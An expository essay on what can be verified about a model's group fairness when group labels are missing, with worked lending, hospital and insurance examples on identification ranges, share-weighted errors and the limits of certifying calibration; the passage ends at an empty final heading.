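# Fairness guarantees without group labels: what can and cannot be verified

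## The fairness criteria and the missing group labels

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how the predictions and decisions of statistical models differ between groups of people, such as races, sexes or age bands. Banks use such models to approve loans, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and employers to sort applications. Researchers have proposed several group-fairness criteria, each of which compares a statistic of the model, such as its approval rate, across groups. The comparison is simple arithmetic with a record of who belongs to which group. Very often nobody has that record, and then it is unclear what anyone can claim about the model's fairness.

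A model with no access to race or sex can still sort people by them, because other features often predict these protected attributes, as Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) pointed out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*.

### The setting

For example, a lender might use a model that takes each applicant's features X, such as income, debts and credit history, and outputs a prediction f(X), the estimated probability that the applicant will repay. The lender turns this prediction into a decision D, which is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not.

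Group membership g is also 1 or 0, and it may depend on attributes Z that are not in X. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, give the example of African Americans aged 40 or over with a credit score above 700. The credit score is in X, while age and race are in Z. A group label records whether a person belongs to a protected group, and the group share, P(g), is the fraction of the population in that group.

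Suppose 1,000 people apply and 200 of them belong to the group, so P(g) = 0.2. The model scores each applicant either 0.8 or 0.4, and the lender approves only those who score 0.8.

| | Score 0.8 (approved) | of whom repay | Score 0.4 (refused) | of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group members | 50 | 25 | 150 | 75 |
| Everyone else | 450 | 375 | 350 | 125 |
| All applicants | 500 | 400 | 500 | 200 |

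(A real lender rarely learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The example ignores this, since missing outcomes are a separate problem from missing groups.)

Judged by the bottom row alone, the model seems excellent. Exactly 80% of the people scored 0.8 repay, and 40% of those scored 0.4 would repay.

### Comparing rates between groups

Demographic parity means that the rate of favourable decisions is the same in every group:

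P(D = 1 | g = 1) = P(D = 1 | g = 0)

In the table, the lender approves 50 of 200 members (25%) and 450 of 800 others (56%), a gap of 31 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues objected that a lender can meet this criterion by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. They also objected that even a perfect predictor fails the criterion if repayment rates differ between groups.

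Their alternative, equalized odds, compares people with the same outcome:

P(D = 1 | g = 1, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | g = 0, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, this requires equal true positive rates, the share of applicants who would repay that get a loan. For y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates, the share of applicants who would not repay that get one. Here the lender approves 25 of the 100 group members who would repay and 375 of the 500 non-members who would, so the true positive rates are 25% and 75%. It also approves 25 of the 100 members and 75 of the 300 non-members who would not repay, so both false positive rates are 25%. The model fails equalized odds because the true positive rates differ by 50 percentage points, even though the false positive rates match. It also fails equal opportunity, a weaker criterion that requires only equal true positive rates.

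### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Other criteria ask whether the scores are right about the group, without asking that anything be equal across groups. A model is unbiased on a group if the average prediction in the group equals the average outcome:

E[f(X) | g = 1] = E[Y | g = 1]

The scores for the 200 members add up to 50 × 0.8 + 150 × 0.4 = 100 expected repayments, and 100 members repay, so the model is unbiased on the group as a whole.

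It is also useless for them. Half of the members repay at either score, so the score carries no information about who in the group is a good risk. Unbiasedness misses this because the errors at 0.8 and at 0.4 cancel. Calibration on a group catches it by checking each score separately:

E[Y | g = 1, f(X) = v] = v, for every score v

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) gives the same condition for bins of people. In each bin, the fraction of group members with the outcome should match the bin's score. The fraction is 0.5 among members scored 0.8, an error of 0.3, and also 0.5 among members scored 0.4, an error of 0.1.

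*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a loophole that calibration also has. A lender could give every member of the group the group's average as their score, here 0.5. These scores are perfectly calibrated on the group, but a cut-off above 0.5 excludes all 100 members who would repay. The researchers worried about a lender that focuses on distinguishing between applicants outside the group, where the profits are, and gives everyone inside it the same low score.

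The remedy is to require accuracy on many groups at once, including subgroups of the protected one. Let G be a stated collection of groups, which may overlap. Multiaccuracy requires a predictor to be approximately unbiased on every group in G, and multicalibration requires it to be approximately calibrated on each. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues intended G to be very large, for example every group defined by a combination of four attributes.

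Suppose 40 of the 200 members own their homes, and their average score is 0.5, the same as for the rest of the group. If 32 of the 40 repay, their repayment rate is 0.8, so the predictions for them are 0.3 too low on average. The model is unbiased on the group as a whole, but it fails multiaccuracy if G includes the group's homeowners.

Equalized odds and calibration can conflict even when the model is not at fault. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine forecasts made a year ahead for ten winter days in two cities, with an 80% chance of rain each day in city A and 20% in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecasts are calibrated and about as good as they could be. But on the sunny days, they gave an 80% chance of rain in A and 20% in B, so they fail a criterion that requires equal error rates. Choosing between the two families of criteria requires a judgment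 about the particular use. Bharti and colleagues argue for calibration in breast cancer screening, where risk rises with age and forcing equal false positive rates could mean missing cancers in older women.

### Two ways of writing a group's error

Approximate criteria need a measure of error, and the literature has two. For unbiasedness they are:

within-group error = |E[f(X) − Y | g = 1]|

share-weighted error = |E[g · (f(X) − Y)]|

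The within-group error averages over members only. The share-weighted error averages over the whole population, with every non-member counting as zero. Splitting that average into members and non-members gives the conversion:

E[g · (f(X) − Y)] = P(g) · E[f(X) − Y | g = 1] + (1 − P(g)) · 0

The share-weighted error is the within-group error times the group share. The homeowners make up 4% of all applicants, so their within-group error of 0.3 becomes a share-weighted error of 0.012. The share-weighted error is small even though the predictions for these forty people are thirty points too low.

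Calibration error converts in the same way. Within the group, 25% of members have a score with an error of 0.3 and 75% have a score with an error of 0.1, so the average error is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.15. Multiplying this by the group's share, 0.2, gives a share-weighted error of 0.03.

Authors use both forms, often under the same name. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defined their criteria within the group. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, used the share-weighted form, as do Bharti and colleagues, while *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) divides by the group's share to recover the within-group form. Share-weighting has a reasonable statistical justification. Small groups rarely appear in a sample, and *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) argues that a guarantee should therefore weaken as a group's probability falls. But this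 gives minorities a weaker guarantee where they need it.

Kim and colleagues bound the rate of wrong classifications inside a group by 2(α + τ)/γ, where α is the share-weighted tolerance, γ is a lower limit on the group's share, and τ measures how far the best available test in the collection is from matching the outcomes inside the group. This bound is weaker for smaller groups. With α = 0.01 and a perfect test (τ = 0), at most 10% of classifications are wrong for a group with a 20% share. For a group with a 2% share, the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing.

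*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) includes a definition that explicitly exempts small groups. For a tolerance ε, it requires either the within-group error or the group share to be at most ε, so groups with a share below ε get no protection.

### Why the labels are missing

Many auditing studies use data that already include group labels. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), for instance, treats the protected attribute as a recorded column. Outside research datasets, the attribute is often missing, and usually not by the auditor's choice. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) distinguishes cases where an attribute is deliberately left out of a model from cases where the information is missing, inaccessible or restricted by regulation.

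US consumer lending is the clearest case of restrictions on collecting group labels. Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, apart from listed exceptions. The main exception is mortgages, for which lenders generally have to collect race, ethnicity and sex. A lender auditing its car loans or credit cards therefore starts without labels, unless it uses a narrower exception such as the one for self-tests.

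Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, attribute the gaps in health plans' race data to the cost of collection and to people's reluctance to reveal their race for fear of discrimination. The data have become more complete, but the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA, 2024), which measures the quality of US health plans, told insurance regulators that this growth probably came from statistical estimates of race and that plans' use of self-reported data was mostly flat.

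Some companies ask people for their group labels but get few replies. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that LinkedIn has self-reported race or ethnicity for about 6% of its US members, from a voluntary survey. That is still many people, but those who chose to answer may differ from those who did not.

In this literature, "ground truth" also normally means self-report. Osoba and colleagues call their survey answers the "golden" set, while describing race as socially constructed. The convention is sensible, but someone's self-reported race can differ from the race a loan officer would perceive, and if the officer discriminates by appearance, perceived race drives the harm. Official records can mix self-reported and perceived race. When a lender collects race for a self-test under Regulation B, it may fill in some missing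 answers from "visual observation or surname", and must warn applicants if it will. An audit against such records partly measures disparities by perceived race.

### What an auditor can claim

Sampling noise is one reason an auditor may misjudge the size of a gap, but enough data can make it negligible. If a lender has group labels for a random sample of 60 applicants, its estimate of the approval gap will be rough, and with 6,000 it will be much better. Small groups need more data, sometimes a lot more. In the learning algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of about 2.8 each time the smallest group's share halves.

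Kallus and colleagues call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observable data fixes it uniquely, and unidentifiable if several values are consistent with that distribution. More data of the same kind cannot make an unidentifiable quantity identifiable. Suppose the lender in the example approved 500 of 1,000 applicants and knows that 200 applicants belong to the group, but not which ones. It could have approved anywhere from 0 to 200 of them, so the group's approval rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. With a million applicants in the same proportions, the range would be the same. The set of all values consistent with the observable data is the identification range, and only a new kind of information or an added assumption can narrow it. Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate of an unidentified gap "spurious".

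An auditor who says that a model satisfies a criterion is making a claim about the population, which is true or false whether or not anyone can check it. The model in the table violates equalized odds even if the lender has only the bottom row.

An estimated gap is a single number computed from data. It is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it, such as the assumption that people who answered a survey resemble those who did not.

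A bounded gap is one known to lie within a stated range. If the range is −5 to 40 points, the auditor cannot tell which group the lender favours. A range of 10 to 40 shows that a gap exists but not its exact size. Some bounds depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as the error rate of a proxy (a feature like surname, or a prediction made from such features, that stands in for the label), so the auditor may be unable to calculate the range even when the theorem is correct.

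A certified criterion comes with a certificate, an upper bound on the violation that the auditor can compute from the available data. Bharti and colleagues propose deploying a model if the bound is below the tolerance and pausing if it is not. A high certificate does not prove that the model is unfair, since the true violation may be far lower. A low certificate can also mislead readers if they mistake a bound on share-weighted error for a bound on within-group error. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, a certificate of 0.02 on the share-weighted error still allows a within-group error of 1, the largest possible.

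## How far a gap between groups can be known without joint data

An auditor without group labels for a lender's applicants can often get labels for other people. The US census publishes the racial make-up of neighbourhoods and of common surnames, and the lender has its applicants' names and addresses on file. Kallus and colleagues worked out the identification range, which is the range of gaps consistent with two such sources when individual records can't be linked. This range is sometimes narrow enough to be useful, but often too wide.

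### Two datasets with nobody in common

The main dataset holds each applicant's decision D, outcome Y and proxies W, such as surname and ZIP code, but no group label. The auxiliary dataset holds proxies and group labels but no decisions or outcomes. The auditor cannot join the two datasets, perhaps because they share no identifier or because the auxiliary dataset is only a table of percentages, as most census tables are.

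With unlimited data, the auditor would know the exact distributions of (D, Y, W) and (g, W). They might know, for example, that 95% of a town's applicants belong to group a and that the lender approves 70% of the town's applicants. But neither dataset records how the approvals divide between group a and everyone else. Statisticians call this problem ecological inference, and it also comes up when researchers use precinct totals to estimate how different groups voted.

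### One free number per town

Suppose two towns have 1,000 loan applicants each, and everyone belongs to group a or group b. In town 1, 95% of applicants belong to group a and the lender approves 70% of all applicants. In town 2, 5% belong to group a and the lender approves 50%. The town is the only proxy for group membership.

Let t be the number of group a applicants in town 1 whom the lender approved. The row and column totals then fix the rest of the table:

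| Town 1 | Group a | Group b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | t | 700 − t | 700 |
| Refused | 950 − t | t − 650 | 300 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The table has four unknown cells, but any one of them determines the other three. No cell can be negative, so t, the number of approvals in group a, must lie between 650 and 700. Even if the lender approved all 50 members of group b, the other 650 approvals must have gone to group a.

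Town 2 has only 50 members of group a and 500 approvals, so the lender approved between 0 and 50 of them. Across both towns, it approved between 650 and 750 of the 1,000 members of group a. The rest of its 1,200 approvals went to group b. If it approved 650 members of group a, the approval rates are 65% for group a and 55% for group b. If it approved 750, they are 75% and 45%. The auditor can therefore be certain that the lender approved group a at a higher rate, but can only narrow the gap to between 10 and 30 percentage points.

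For any proxy value w, let p be the share of people with that value who belong to group a, and r the share whom the lender approves. The share who are both in group a and approved must satisfy

max(0, p + r − 1) ≤ P(g = a, D = 1 | W = w) ≤ min(p, r)

These are the Fréchet-Hoeffding limits. The upper limit holds because the overlap of two sets cannot be larger than either set. The lower limit holds because two sets whose sizes add up to more than the whole population must overlap by at least the excess. Kallus and colleagues apply the limits at each proxy value and average the results over the population.

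This range is sharp, meaning that every value in it is the gap in some population that matches both datasets. In the example, the gap is 30 points if the lender refused every member of group b in town 1 and approved every member of group a in town 2. It is 10 points if the lender approved every member of group b in town 1 and refused every member of group a in town 2. Ruling out either end would require further information.

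Now suppose the auditor loses the column that records the town. The 2,000 applicants are now a single population, half of it in group a, with 60% approved. Under the limits, the lender could have approved anywhere from 20% to 100% of group a, with the rate for group b falling from 100% to 20% as the rate for group a rises. The gap can therefore be anything from −80 to +80 points. The people and decisions are the same as before, but the auditor no longer has a proxy.

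### What sets the width

With two groups, the limits lead to a simple formula for the width of the range:

width = average of min(p, 1 − p, r, 1 − r) ÷ (P(a) · P(b))

The average is over the whole population, and P(a) and P(b) are the two group shares. In each of the two towns, the smallest of the four numbers is 0.05, so the width is 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2, or 20 points. With the towns merged, the smallest number is 0.4, so the width is 0.4 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6, or 160 points.

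A proxy value adds little to the width of the range of possible gaps if nearly everyone who has it belongs to the same group. It also adds little if the lender approves nearly everyone who has it, or nearly nobody. Research on proxies has mostly measured how well they predict race, but Kallus and colleagues point out that a proxy that predicts the decision narrows the range just as much.

The formula gives loose bounds for small groups because the product of the shares is in the denominator. Suppose a group makes up 2% of applicants in every town and the lender approves 60% everywhere. The group's approval rate could then be anything from 0 to 100%, and the gap anything from −61 to +41 percentage points.

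Segregation narrows the range of possible gaps, but not always enough to show which group has the higher approval rate. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 200 belong to the group. In one neighbourhood, 152 of the 160 applicants are group members, and the lender approves 112 people. The other 48 members are scattered among the remaining 9,840 applicants, of whom the lender approves 60%. The lender must have approved between 104 and 112 of the 152, but could have approved any number of the 48. The group's approval rate is therefore between 52% and 80%, and the gap between its rate and everyone else's is between −8 and +20 percentage points. Even though three quarters of the group live in a neighbourhood where they make up 95% of applicants, the auditor cannot tell whether the lender approves them more or less often than others. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 48 members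 who live elsewhere.

### When the range shrinks to a point

Mathematicians call a joint distribution with given margins a coupling. A gap is unidentified if two couplings match both datasets but have different gaps. The 10-point and 30-point populations in the two towns are such a pair.

The width formula extends this argument to every case with two groups. The width is zero only if, for almost every person, at least one of p, 1 − p, r and 1 − r is zero, meaning that the proxies determine either the person's group or the lender's decision. Kallus and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the unobserved joint distribution, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for identifying the approval gap. The proxies can determine the group for some people and the decision for others. For example, the condition holds for residents of a town where everyone belongs to group a, and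 for residents of a mixed town where the lender refuses everyone.

An auditor can check this condition using each dataset separately, but in practice it almost always fails. Surname and neighbourhood do not determine everyone's race, and a lender that decided by surname and address alone would break the law.

The auditor has a more promising option when an algorithm makes the decisions. If those decisions follow exactly from the algorithm's inputs, and the auxiliary dataset contains all those inputs alongside group labels, the auditor could run the model on that dataset. But public data would then have to include credit histories and everything else the model uses. Even then, the auditor could measure only the approval gap. Measuring gaps in true or false positive rates would require proxies that also determine repayment, and no list of features does that.

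The other way to identify the gap is to assume conditional independence, which means that among people with the same proxies, group membership and decisions are unrelated. In the two towns, the lender would then approve both groups at the same rate within each town, which puts the gap at 18 points. The assumption rules out unequal treatment of the two groups within a town, which is part of what a fairness audit looks for. It can also fail without any discrimination because, as Kallus and colleagues note, credit scores may be related to both race and approval even among people with the same surname and address.

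An auditor could try a weaker assumption, such as that approval rates differ by at most 10 points between the groups within each town. The range for the two towns would then shrink from 10–30 points to about 16–20. But all of that improvement comes from the 10-point limit, which neither dataset can test. Kallus and colleagues advise against relaxing conditional independence in this way because, they write, "we do not expect it to hold even slightly". That seems too strict as a general rule. A lender's past audits might support some limit, and an auditor who states the limit openly lets readers judge it. Without such evidence, the limit is a guess, and the narrower range is no more reliable than that guess.

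### Whether the two datasets describe the same people

The calculation is also valid only if both datasets describe the same population. Census tables cover residents, while the lender's records cover applicants, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose group a makes up 95% of the residents of town 1 but only 80% of its loan applicants. The range for the two towns is then −2 to +49 points, rather than the 10 to 30 points calculated from the census figure. An auditor who used the census figure would conclude that the gap must be positive, when it could also be zero or slightly negative.

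A mismatch in the make-up of the applicants within a town causes the problem here. A mismatch in the sizes of the towns is easier to handle, because the lender's records show how many applicants come from each one.

Sampling error is a smaller problem, but the ends of the range are estimates too. Errors in the estimated shares and approval rates can shift these ends, so Kallus and colleagues add correction terms that make their effect negligible in large samples. This gives a confidence interval that covers the whole range with, say, 95% probability.

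### Gaps in true positive rates

Gaps in true positive rates are harder to bound than approval gaps. The auditor needs to know how many members of a group would repay and how many of those the lender approved, but can determine neither from the available data. Within each town, every applicant has one of four combinations of decision and outcome, and splitting these between two groups leaves three free numbers, compared with one for the approval gap.

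Suppose, again ignoring the problem of missing outcomes, that the applicants in the two towns divide as follows:

| | Approved, would repay | Refused, would repay | Approved, would not repay | Refused, would not repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Town 2 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 300 |

The gap in true positive rates is smallest if all 50 members of group b in town 1 would repay and are approved, and all 50 members of group a in town 2 would repay but are refused. The lender then approves 550 of the 700 creditworthy members of group a (79%) and 450 of the 600 in group b (75%), a gap of 3.6 points. The gap is largest if those 100 people would all still repay, but the 50 in town 1 are refused and the 50 in town 2 are approved. The rates are then 93% and 58%. The gap can therefore be between 3.6 and 34.5 points, a range about 1.5 times as wide as the range for the approval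 gap.

Kallus and colleagues give formulas for both ends of the range of possible gaps when there are two groups. With three or more groups, the gaps constrain each other, because an approval that went to a Black applicant cannot also have gone to an Asian applicant. The possible values then form a region instead of an interval. For approval gaps, the auditor can trace this region by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints. For gaps in true positive rates, the auditor has to search over several such programs.

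### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on two datasets that contain race. They hid the link between race and decisions, then compared the range with the true gap.

One dataset consists of 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011–2012, made by White, Black, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with incomes up to $100,000. The records include self-reported race but not surnames, so the researchers used the applicant's county, income, or both as proxies. They had no data on defaults and looked only at approval gaps.

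Every range contained the true gap, but all were large. Income alone gave the widest range. County predicted race better than income did, but adding income to county barely narrowed the range. None of the proxies predicted approval well. The researchers concluded that it was nearly impossible to say anything reliable about the gaps from such data.

They then tried assuming that the proportion of approved applicants who are Black changes smoothly with income, so that it is similar at $50,000 and $51,000. They assumed the same for the other groups and for refused applicants. The plain range includes cases where the proportion jumps from one income to the next, and the smoothness assumption rules out the most erratic of these.

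With this assumption, the range for income showed that the lenders approved White applicants at about the same rate as Black applicants or more often. The size of that gap remained very uncertain, and so did the direction of the gap between White applicants and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants. This modest gain is close to a best case. The smoothness assumption limits how fast the proportions can change with income, and the researchers chose the smallest limit that the data allowed. Any looser limit would give a range at least as wide.

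The other dataset covers patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between people. Kallus and colleagues used data on 4,891 White, Black and Asian patients whose doctors had found the right dose by adjusting it over several weeks. They built a model that recommends either a high dose (above 35 mg a week) or a low one. The true positive rate is the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the model recommends one. Their proxies were variants of two genes, the patient's other medications, or both.

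The genetic proxies alone showed that the true positive rate was higher for White patients than for Asian patients. Adding medications showed that this gap was substantial. The combined proxies also showed, at 95% confidence, that the rate was higher for Black patients than for all other patients. But no set of proxies showed whether it was higher for Black or White patients. These findings are compatible because "all other patients" includes Asian patients, for whom the model did worse.

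The genetic range was narrower because the genes help predict both a patient's race and the model's recommendation. They are so strongly related to race that an earlier research consortium recommended using a patient's race to fill in missing genotypes. They are also among the best predictors of the right dose, and the model used them as inputs, so they are closely related to its recommendations. A county has no comparable connection with a lender's decision.

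Few auditors will have this advantage, because it requires a separate dataset that records both race and these genes for a similar population, and no census does. Both case studies also avoided the problem of mismatched populations. The mortgage study estimated race and approval probabilities from the same applications, and the warfarin study randomly split one set of patients into a main and an auxiliary dataset. The ranges therefore show how much information is lost when two otherwise ideal datasets can't be linked. With real census data, an auditor would be less certain still, because the populations might differ.

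### When the auditor has the model

A company auditing its own model knows exactly how the model treats each combination of features. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, consider a bank whose model uses savings and occupation. The bank has data on those two features, and a public dataset covers occupation and ethnicity. But the bank doesn't know how savings are distributed among people of each ethnicity within an occupation.

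This problem has the same structure as the two-town example, with occupation in place of town. If savings, occupation and ethnicity each take two values, the full distribution has eight probabilities, and the two datasets leave two free, one for each occupation. The researchers tried 100 values for each free probability, kept the combinations that formed a valid distribution, and calculated the model's approval gap for each.

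In 25,000 simulated audits made from 1,000 random populations, the true gap was always inside the calculated range. However, the range was wide for an approval gap, averaging 57 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's, so a ratio of 1 means parity. Its range had an average width of 1.83.

In most of the simulations, the bank's data and the public data differed in how common each occupation was, but the ranges still contained the true gap. The method takes only the mix of savings within each occupation from the bank and the rest from the public data, so this difference does no harm if both of those are right. The true gap could still fall outside the range if the mix of savings or the ethnic make-up within an occupation is wrong, as in the town where 80% of applicants belonged to group a instead of 95%.

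Ramineni and colleagues also suggest using the average of all the possible gaps as an estimate, since it differed from the true gap by only 0.2 points on average across the simulations. But the differences had a standard deviation of 15 points, so the average difference was small largely because overestimates and underestimates cancelled. This cancelling doesn't help an auditor who has only one model to assess. Averaging also treats every combination on the grid as equally likely, which nothing in the data supports.

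Their tests on real data are more useful. One used Adult, a standard research dataset of 45,222 people based on US census records, with marital status linking the two halves. Every possible value of the ratio between the sexes was below 0.8. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission treats a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discriminatory impact, so the auditor could report that the ratio fell below this threshold without knowing its exact value.

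The researchers also tested the conditional independence assumption, which here means that among people with the same shared features, each group has the same mix of the bank's private features. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their risk scores, the estimated ratio between races matched the true one to three decimal places. On Adult it was off by 0.047, and on a German credit dataset by 0.178. An auditor with only the separate datasets could not tell how far off their estimate was.

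The grid search quickly becomes impractical. With two private features, one shared feature and two protected attributes, each taking two values, there are 18 free numbers and 10³⁶ combinations to try. Linear programming, as used by Kallus and colleagues, finds the smallest and largest possible approval gaps without listing the distributions in between.

### When only group totals are available

An outside critic may have no individual records. Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026), in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, give the example of a US health insurer that uses a secret method to flag people as at risk of diabetes. The residents of each state form a group. The insurer publishes how many people it flags in each state, and government agencies publish how common diabetes is there.

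In this case, the flagging rate for each group is public, so the critic can calculate the demographic parity gap exactly. But the totals do not show how many of the flagged people have diabetes. Each state has its own two-by-two table of flags against disease, with known row and column totals and one free cell, and the critic cannot calculate error rates without that cell.

The totals still restrict which combinations of accuracy and fairness are possible. Under equalized odds, every state has the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR), so in every state

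flagging rate = FPR + disease rate × (TPR − FPR)

If the insurer's method satisfies equalized odds, the states must lie on a straight line on a graph of flagging rates against disease rates. Suppose 10% of people in state A have diabetes and the insurer flags 10%, while in state B 20% have it and the insurer flags 12%. Only a true positive rate of 28% and a false positive rate of 8% fit both states. The method would therefore miss 72% of people with diabetes and, if the states are the same size, be wrong about 17.6% of the population.

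If the method is unfair, it could be much more accurate. It might flag exactly the right people in state A and miss only 8% of the population in state B, for an overall error of 4%. The critic cannot tell which is true, but can say that the insurer's method is either unfair or quite inaccurate.

In a third state, C, 15% of people have diabetes and the insurer flags 18%. The line through A and B gives a flag rate of 11% for a state with that much diabetes. No single pair of error rates fits all three states, so the method violates equalized odds. The critic has proved this using only the published diabetes rate and flag rate for each state.

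Sabato and Yom-Tov make this reasoning quantitative. They measure unfairness as the fraction of the population that the classifier treats differently from some common baseline, and combine it with the error rate in a quantity called discrepancy. Their algorithm finds the smallest discrepancy consistent with the totals. They apply it to cases including election polls and a method for identifying patients from their internet searches.

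More groups mean more totals that a fair classifier has to match. With only two groups, as in states A and B, some pair of error rates will often match both totals, and Sabato and Yom-Tov warn that the bound can then be very loose. The same applies if two groups make up nearly the whole population. This is a problem for audits by sex, or by race where one minority is much larger than the others.

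The measure also, in effect, weights unfair treatment by the share of the population it affects. A classifier that applies a completely different standard to 1% of the population has an unfairness of at most 0.01, however badly it treats them.

Unlike a certificate, Sabato and Yom-Tov's lower limit on unfairness can show that a model is unacceptable, but a model with a limit of zero may still be very unfair. The method also requires counts of the predictions by group, which are easy to get for states of residence. For race, the insurer would need group labels that it usually lacks, so the method helps critics who cannot see individual records more than companies that never collected the labels.

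### Whether wide ranges are useful

A regulator deciding which lenders to investigate might object that a range of −80 to +80 points is no help, and might prefer a rough estimate. The ends of a range can also be implausible. For the gap in the two towns to be 30 points, the lender must have refused every member of group b in town 1 while approving 74% of group a. Ramineni and colleagues accept that many of the distributions behind their ranges may be unrealistic.

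Kallus and colleagues reply that a large range is a warning against drawing conclusions the data cannot support. A single estimate from the same data would hide the uncertainty behind an assumption. The tests on COMPAS and the German credit data showed that the same assumption can be almost exactly right in one dataset and badly wrong in another.

Another problem with the objection is that decisions often don't require the exact size of the gap. The range for the two towns shows the gap's direction, as the genetic proxies did for White and Asian patients, and the range for the Adult data shows whether the ratio is below 0.8. An auditor has to calculate a range to know whether it is this informative, which for two groups takes only the formula above.

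An auditor can also use a wide range to decide what data to collect, by seeing which proxy values add most to the width and working out how much a new proxy would narrow it. In the example of the 200 group members, labels for the people in the segregated neighbourhood would remove only a seventh of the width. The rest comes from the 48 members living elsewhere, so the auditor needs labels there, even though those members are much harder to find.

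The objection is right about the far-fetched ends of the range. An auditor who has good reason to rule them out should do so, and report both the wider range and the assumption that narrowed it. But the auditor should not treat a range that includes zero as evidence of fairness, because weak proxies produce wide ranges, which usually include zero. If regulators accepted such a range as a pass, a lender could avoid an adverse finding by choosing the least informative proxies available.

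## Why calibration and unbiasedness cannot be certified for an unlabelled group

Unbiasedness and calibration compare a model's predictions for a group with its members' outcomes. Without group labels, the records can look exactly the same whether the model is right about the group or very wrong, so even the many predictions and outcomes an auditor usually has may not expose a badly served group.

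### Two populations with the same records

A hypothetical hospital has a model that uses a patient's features X to predict the chance that the patient will have to return within a month. The outcome Y is 1 for patients who return. The auditor has X and Y for every patient and can run the model. One group makes up 20% of patients, but membership depends on attributes Z that the hospital never recorded. Membership is independent of X, so a patient of any age or diagnosis has a 20% chance of being in the group. The model gives every patient a score of 0.3, and 30% of the patients with any given features return.

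Two populations of 1,000 patients fit this description:

| | Members who return | Others who return | All who return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 60 of 200 (30%) | 240 of 800 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 |
| Population B | 180 of 200 (90%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 300 of 1,000 |

In population A, the model is unbiased and calibrated on the group. In population B, the within-group error is 0.6, because the model predicts a 30% risk for people whose actual risk is 90%. X and Y have the same joint distribution in both populations, so the auditor's charts and tests give the same results, including perfect overall calibration.

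A and B differ only in group membership, which the auditor can't see. In A, members make up 20% of the patients who return and 20% of those who don't. In B, they make up 60% of the patients who return and about 3% of the rest. It's also possible that all 200 members are among the 300 patients who return, or that none are, so the predictions for the group could be anywhere from 70 points too low to 30 points too high.

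### The general argument

If patients with the same features X can differ in both group membership and outcome Y, an auditor who sees only X and Y cannot determine the group's errors. Even if the auditor knew how common the group was among patients with each set of features, its members could be mostly patients who return or mostly patients who don't. The group's errors would differ between these cases, but the distribution of X and Y would be the same, so no test calculated from X and Y could distinguish them.

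Kurbucz (2026), in *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration*, proves a version of this for an auditor who also has a score for each person's probability of belonging to the group. If X determines that score, a range of populations have the same observable distribution but different outcome gaps between members and non-members with the same features. Kurbucz builds these populations by tying membership to the outcome, as in population B. If membership were instead assigned by lottery among patients with the same features, members and non-members would return at the same rate and the gap would be zero.

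The width of the range depends on how much outcomes vary among people with the same features X, and it is zero if X determines the outcome Y. Kurbucz's theorem gives only a minimum width. For the hospital, it guarantees that the range includes gaps of about 5 points in either direction, but a direct count shows that the gap between members and others could be anywhere from −37.5 to +87.5 points.

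Bharti and colleagues assert the general conclusion, without proof, that "no method exists that can guarantee" multiaccuracy or multicalibration without the true group attributes, let alone correct a model that falls short. The hospital example also supports the claim about correction. In population B, any model that uses only X gives members the same average score as everyone else. An average of 0.9 would be right for members but 0.6 too high for patients as a whole, so no such model can be unbiased for both.

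The statement by Bharti and colleagues holds for tolerances small enough to be informative, for groups that depend on Z, and for an auditor who has only X and Y. Read literally, it is too broad. A share-weighted error cannot exceed the group's share, so any model satisfies multiaccuracy with a tolerance of 0.2 on a group that makes up 20% of patients. Bharti and colleagues also later certify models without individual labels, using proxies whose error rates they know.

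### Would more data help?

As with approval gaps, more records of the same kind cannot help, because both populations have the same distribution of X and Y.

A certification procedure that rarely gives false assurance here must therefore rarely give any assurance. Suppose a procedure examines X and Y and sometimes certifies that the within-group error is below 0.1. It receives the same data in populations A and B, so if it wrongly certifies the model in B at most 5% of the time, it also certifies the model in A at most 5% of the time, even though the model has no error in A.

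When X determines membership, a learner can produce a multicalibrated model with enough records, whereas no number of records is enough for the hospital's hidden group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that keeping the error to at most ε takes about ε⁻³ records, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Halving the tolerance therefore requires about eight times as many records, compared with four times for ordinary calibration.

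### Would better calibration help?

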